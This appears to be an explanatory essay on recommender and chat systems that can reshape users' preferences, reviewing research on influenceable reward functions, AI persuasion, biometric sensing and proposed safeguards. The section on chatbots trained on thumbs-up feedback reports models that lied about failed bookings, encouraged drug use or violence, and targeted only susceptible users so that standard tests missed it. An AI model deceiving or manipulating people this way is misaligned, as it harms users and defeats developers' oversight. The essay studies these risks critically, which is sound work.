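Ratings could produce the same problem, but involuntary signals make it worse. If Ana rated each evening, she could give the crime clips a low mark because she disliked what they were doing to her, or refuse to rate them. Her pulse would rise whether or not she approved, and she could withhold it only by taking off the wristband. The wristband also records continuously, which gives the system many more chances to learn what affects her. Noise in the signal would slow this learning, but it matters less as the recordings accumulate.

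### Which version of a person should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that this problem goes deeper than a badly chosen sensor. Standard methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function. The researchers instead let it depend on her state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the AI system's actions can change. A system that tries to satisfy her at every moment then maximises this total (slightly simplified here):

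$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here *R* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* at time *t*, as judged by the person in her state of mind at that time, θ. Replacing θ with her state of mind at the start, or with her state of mind at the end, gives two other standards. The table applies all three to Ana's evenings, assuming that the documentaries don't change her taste.

| Whose taste sets the score | Documentaries | Crime clips |
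|---|---|---|
| Ana's on each evening | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |
| Ana's at the start | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Ana's at the end | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |

If we judge each evening by her taste at the time, the crime clips come out ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise engagement over time roughly follow this standard. They also prove that, in a simple class of cases where a system can permanently change someone's reward function, it will make the change if the new function is easier to satisfy and the system plans far enough ahead.

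Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help. An assistant that looked only one evening ahead would choose the documentaries, by 2 points to 1. But a system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

Judging the clips by the taste Ana ends up with favours them even more. This standard rests on the idea that people often understand their lives better in hindsight, but it ignores any objection Ana had before she changed. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training chatbots, where raters judge a reply after reading it. The training can then reward replies that flatter raters or hide information from them.

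Judging by her initial taste gives the right answer here, but only because that taste was worth protecting. If she had already been hooked on crime clips, an assistant using this standard would keep her watching them and try to draw her back if she lost interest, which the researchers call lock-in.

The initial standard can even push someone away from the values it is meant to serve. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant gets him writing. He finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still measures success by what he wanted at the start.

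No one can tell from the scores alone which standard is right. Suppose the assistant had shown Ana opera instead of crime clips, and over the three evenings she had gone from bored to enthralled. The scores could be identical, but many people would think the assistant had done her a favour. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by telling several different stories that fit one set of scores. As with values changed by experience, someone has to decide which changes are legitimate.

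### Chatbots trained on a thumbs up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people if its training rewarded their approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the model's replies a thumbs up or down. The team trained the model to favour the kinds of replies that were rated well, then repeated the process with more simulated users.

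Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, to agree with extreme political opinions, and to leave out the drawbacks when users asked whether to try something harmful. In conversations modelled on therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or become violent.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding them. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the other 98% were independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible 2% and to give everyone else sensible advice. It still did this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility and it had to rely on other cues.

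Such targeting is hard to notice. If 2% of users are susceptible, a developer who reads 100 conversations chosen at random has a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also did not distinguish the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users from the original model.

The researchers also tried to prevent the problem. Mixing in safety training examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

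The experiment shows that a small minority of users rewarding such behaviour could be enough. No real people took part, so it does not show how often real users would reward it. The researchers found similar effects in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, and they expect better training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. In some conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would change the person's opinion most. Selecting replies this way made the chatbots modestly more persuasive, moving opinions 2.3 points further on a 100-point scale with open models and about 0.6 points further with commercial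 ones.

### Whether personal data makes influence stronger

If knowing Ana well let a system influence her much more, the records that reveal her values would also make her easier to manipulate. The best-known evidence for this concern is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

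The researchers measured how each type of opponent changed the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side after the debate. They compared each type with a human opponent who had no personal information about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without it | +22% | −16% to +77% |
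| Human with personal information | −16% | −42% to +23% |

The 81% compares GPT-4 with personal information to a person without it, so it combines the effect of the information with any other advantage GPT-4 had. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates that effect. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, corrected a calculation error. In the corrected results, the information raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a confidence interval from −3% to +128%. The experiment therefore suggests that personal information helped GPT-4, but doesn't establish it.

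Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants and could detect much smaller effects. All three of their personalisation methods used people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and two also used nine demographic and political details. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average, and none of the three methods added more than 1 point. A model told only to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling it to supply facts and evidence added another 2.3. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so the persuasion was not always rational.

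After the correction, the two studies conflict less than they first appeared. The range of plausible effects in the debates is wide enough to include a small benefit like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. A chatbot can also learn a lot about people from an ordinary conversation, since they explain what they think and why. Six demographic facts may add little to that, and a good argument about a political issue may work on most people even if it isn't tailored to them.

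Researchers also mean different things by personalisation. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues matched messages to people's psychological profiles and found that the matched messages had more influence than general ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) draws on earlier work that separates signalling that a message is meant for someone, telling her something about herself, and addressing what drives her behaviour. These may not be equally effective. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than general ones in one study but not in another, while appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than general ones in both. A persuader may therefore do worse with inaccurate personal data than with none.

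Most of this research measures opinions, which may be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how much a method changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour. In one of its studies, supplying information was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get people to sign a petition. Personal data could therefore affect Ana's conduct more or less than it affects her survey answers.

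### A chatbot that read heart rate and pupil size

A face, a voice or a pulse can show how each sentence affects someone, whereas age and political affiliation stay the same throughout a conversation. Developers are already building systems that respond to such signals. *Aura* (2026) adjusts a language model's reply mid-reply based on the user's facial reactions, and *Sympatheia* (2026) is a voice assistant that adapts to the user's emotions to be more empathetic.

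*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden body signals could make a chatbot more persuasive. Each of 24 people wore a virtual reality headset and had four conversations of six to eight minutes in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

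While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%).

Once participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the signals made little difference to their ratings. But the researchers found no clear sign that knowing made participants' opinions harder to change. One participant said of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." The conversations after the disclosure always came last, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings.

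These are large effects for such a small study, and they may not come from reading people accurately. When the chatbot had the signals, it asked fewer questions and made more plain assertions, which could have been more persuasive regardless of the person's pulse. The researchers switched the signals and the instructions on and off together. In a preliminary test, judges rarely noticed any adaptation unless the chatbot had both, so the signals did affect what it wrote. Researchers could test whether the signals need to be the person's own by secretly giving the chatbot somebody else's heart rate. If it were just as persuasive, the style would explain the result.

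Video might also make an AI persuader more effective by giving it a face. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. But that research doesn't address what a persuader could gain from reading its audience's body signals.

### Penalising changes from a baseline

A developer could subtract points whenever the assistant makes Ana's taste different from what it would otherwise have been. The crime clips change her taste on two of the three evenings. A penalty of 2 points for each of those evenings would lower the clips' score from 9 to 5, below the documentaries' 6. With a penalty of 1 point, the clips would still win with 7. The developer therefore has to choose a large enough penalty without knowing in advance how much the assistant could gain by changing her taste.

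The penalty would also stop the assistant from introducing her to opera. A tutor or therapist is useful mainly for the changes they bring about.

The baseline is also hard to choose. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues point out that if the baseline is how the person was at the start, even changes from keeping up with the news count as harm. A better baseline is how she would have changed without the assistant, but nobody can observe that, and it becomes harder to estimate the longer she uses the assistant. She might also have changed for the worse on her own. If Ana would have grown lonelier that year, an assistant judged against this baseline would get no credit for preventing it.

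### Separating the learner from the actor

Another proposal is to have one system estimate Ana's values and a second act on that estimate, with no reward for her later reactions. The second system would have no incentive to make her easier to please. The crime clips score only 3 by her taste at the start.

But a fixed estimate has the same problems as the initial standard, including lock-in and Derek's unhappy career. Updating the estimate from time to time does not fully solve them, because each update measures a person whom the second system has already influenced. If that system has been showing Ana crime clips, the next estimate may show that she likes them. The system that learns her values can also influence her through the questions it asks.

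### Personal models under the user's control

Ana could instead have her own model, which no advertiser or care-home company could direct. This would remove some bad motives, but if the model learned from her pulse, it would still score 9 for changing her taste and 6 for serving it.

A personal model might be more manipulative than one judged by paid raters. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about its paid raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A model trained on one user's feedback can learn what works on that user, and they expect the effects they found to be worse in models tailored to individuals. Keeping the model private would also make manipulation harder for others to detect. In their experiments, another model found the more obvious manipulation by examining conversations like those used in training, and outsiders would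 not have access to such conversations.

Ana's control would mean more if she could see what the model was using and switch it off. Wei and colleagues recommend an indicator that always shows when body signals are shaping replies, a log that others can check, and a way to turn off the sensing without losing the service. A log would show when the assistant used her pulse, but she would still have to work out whether it had manipulated her. In nine experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so looking for manipulative phrases is not a reliable test.

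### Asking for endorsement afterwards

Developers could also ask Ana later whether she endorses what the assistant did. This would catch influence she comes to regret but miss the most successful manipulation, because someone whose values have changed may be sincerely glad of the change. If the assistant's reward depended on her answer, it would also have an incentive to influence that answer.

Waiting before asking Ana would help, particularly if she stopped using the assistant in the meantime. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect on their opinions remained. A month's break might therefore remove more than half of a similar influence on Ana, though a single conversation is weak evidence about the effects of using an assistant for years.

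In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a system should act only if every reward function the person might have, now or later, rates the result at least as highly as leaving her alone. That would rule out both the crime clips and the opera. By Ana's taste at the start, three evenings of opera score 3, compared with 6 for the documentaries she would have chosen. In several of the researchers' examples, the rule allows the system only to do nothing.

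They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes change, even with no theory of which wishes should count. A friend who thought Ana would come to love opera would usually tell her so and invite her along, and Ana could say no.
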